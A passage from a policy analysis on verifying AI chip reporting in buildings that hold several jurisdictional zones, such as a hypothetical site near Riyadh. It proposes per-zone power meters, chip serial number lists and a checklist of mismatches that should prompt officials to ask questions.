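All these checks are weakest when one building contains several zones. Suppose a building near Riyadh has 84 MW of computing equipment split among an extended hub under American law, a virtual hub and an ordinary Saudi hall. The extended hub's operator reports 20,000 H100s, which would need 28 MW. The building's meter reading fits that report, but it would fit equally well if the extended hub had 51,000 H100s, enough to cross the cluster threshold, and the other two areas had a few thousand.

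The other records have the same limitation. One cloud provider may have imported all the chips to a single address, and the three areas may share the cooling equipment on the roof. So the outside evidence covers the building as a whole and doesn't show which side of an internal wall the chips are on, though the duty to report may depend on that.

Staff could also carry servers from one area to another without creating a shipping record. In a virtual hub, the provider can use software to reassign chips from a French customer to a Japanese one, which changes the law governing their content without moving any hardware. Fast power metering may not help much either. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that one workload used 90 per cent of the AI equipment's peak power, and three tenants of similar size would produce a signal that is harder to interpret.

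The most practical remedy is a separate meter where the electricity supply enters each zone. Since a Saudi hub would have to be physically isolated anyway, requiring a separate supply would be a modest extra condition. Officials could then add up the readings and compare them with the power drawn by all the building's computing equipment. If the zones and the ordinary hall together drew 60 MW and the building's computing equipment drew 84 MW, 24 MW would be unexplained. That could supply about 17,000 H100s, well below the threshold, or 9,600 Rubin chips, well above it.

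Meters don't identify chips, so each operator should also list its chips' serial numbers by hall. The supplier state could check these against its sales records. Baker and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that tracking chips as they change hands could work even if a developer used many small clusters.

### Mismatches that should prompt questions

A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a hall that the operator has not yet filled. Officials should still ask the operator to explain if:

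- the computing equipment draws more power than the reported chips could use at their rated maximum
- the reported chip model differs from the one in the sales records, even if the number of chips agrees
- suppliers delivered far more chips to an address than all the zones and halls there report together
- cooling fans were turning weeks before the reported start date
- the owner's accounts show a billion dollars of new hardware, but its reported inventory has not changed
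- the readings for the separate zones and halls do not add up to the building's total
- a site used too little electricity to have performed the training run that a developer says took place there.
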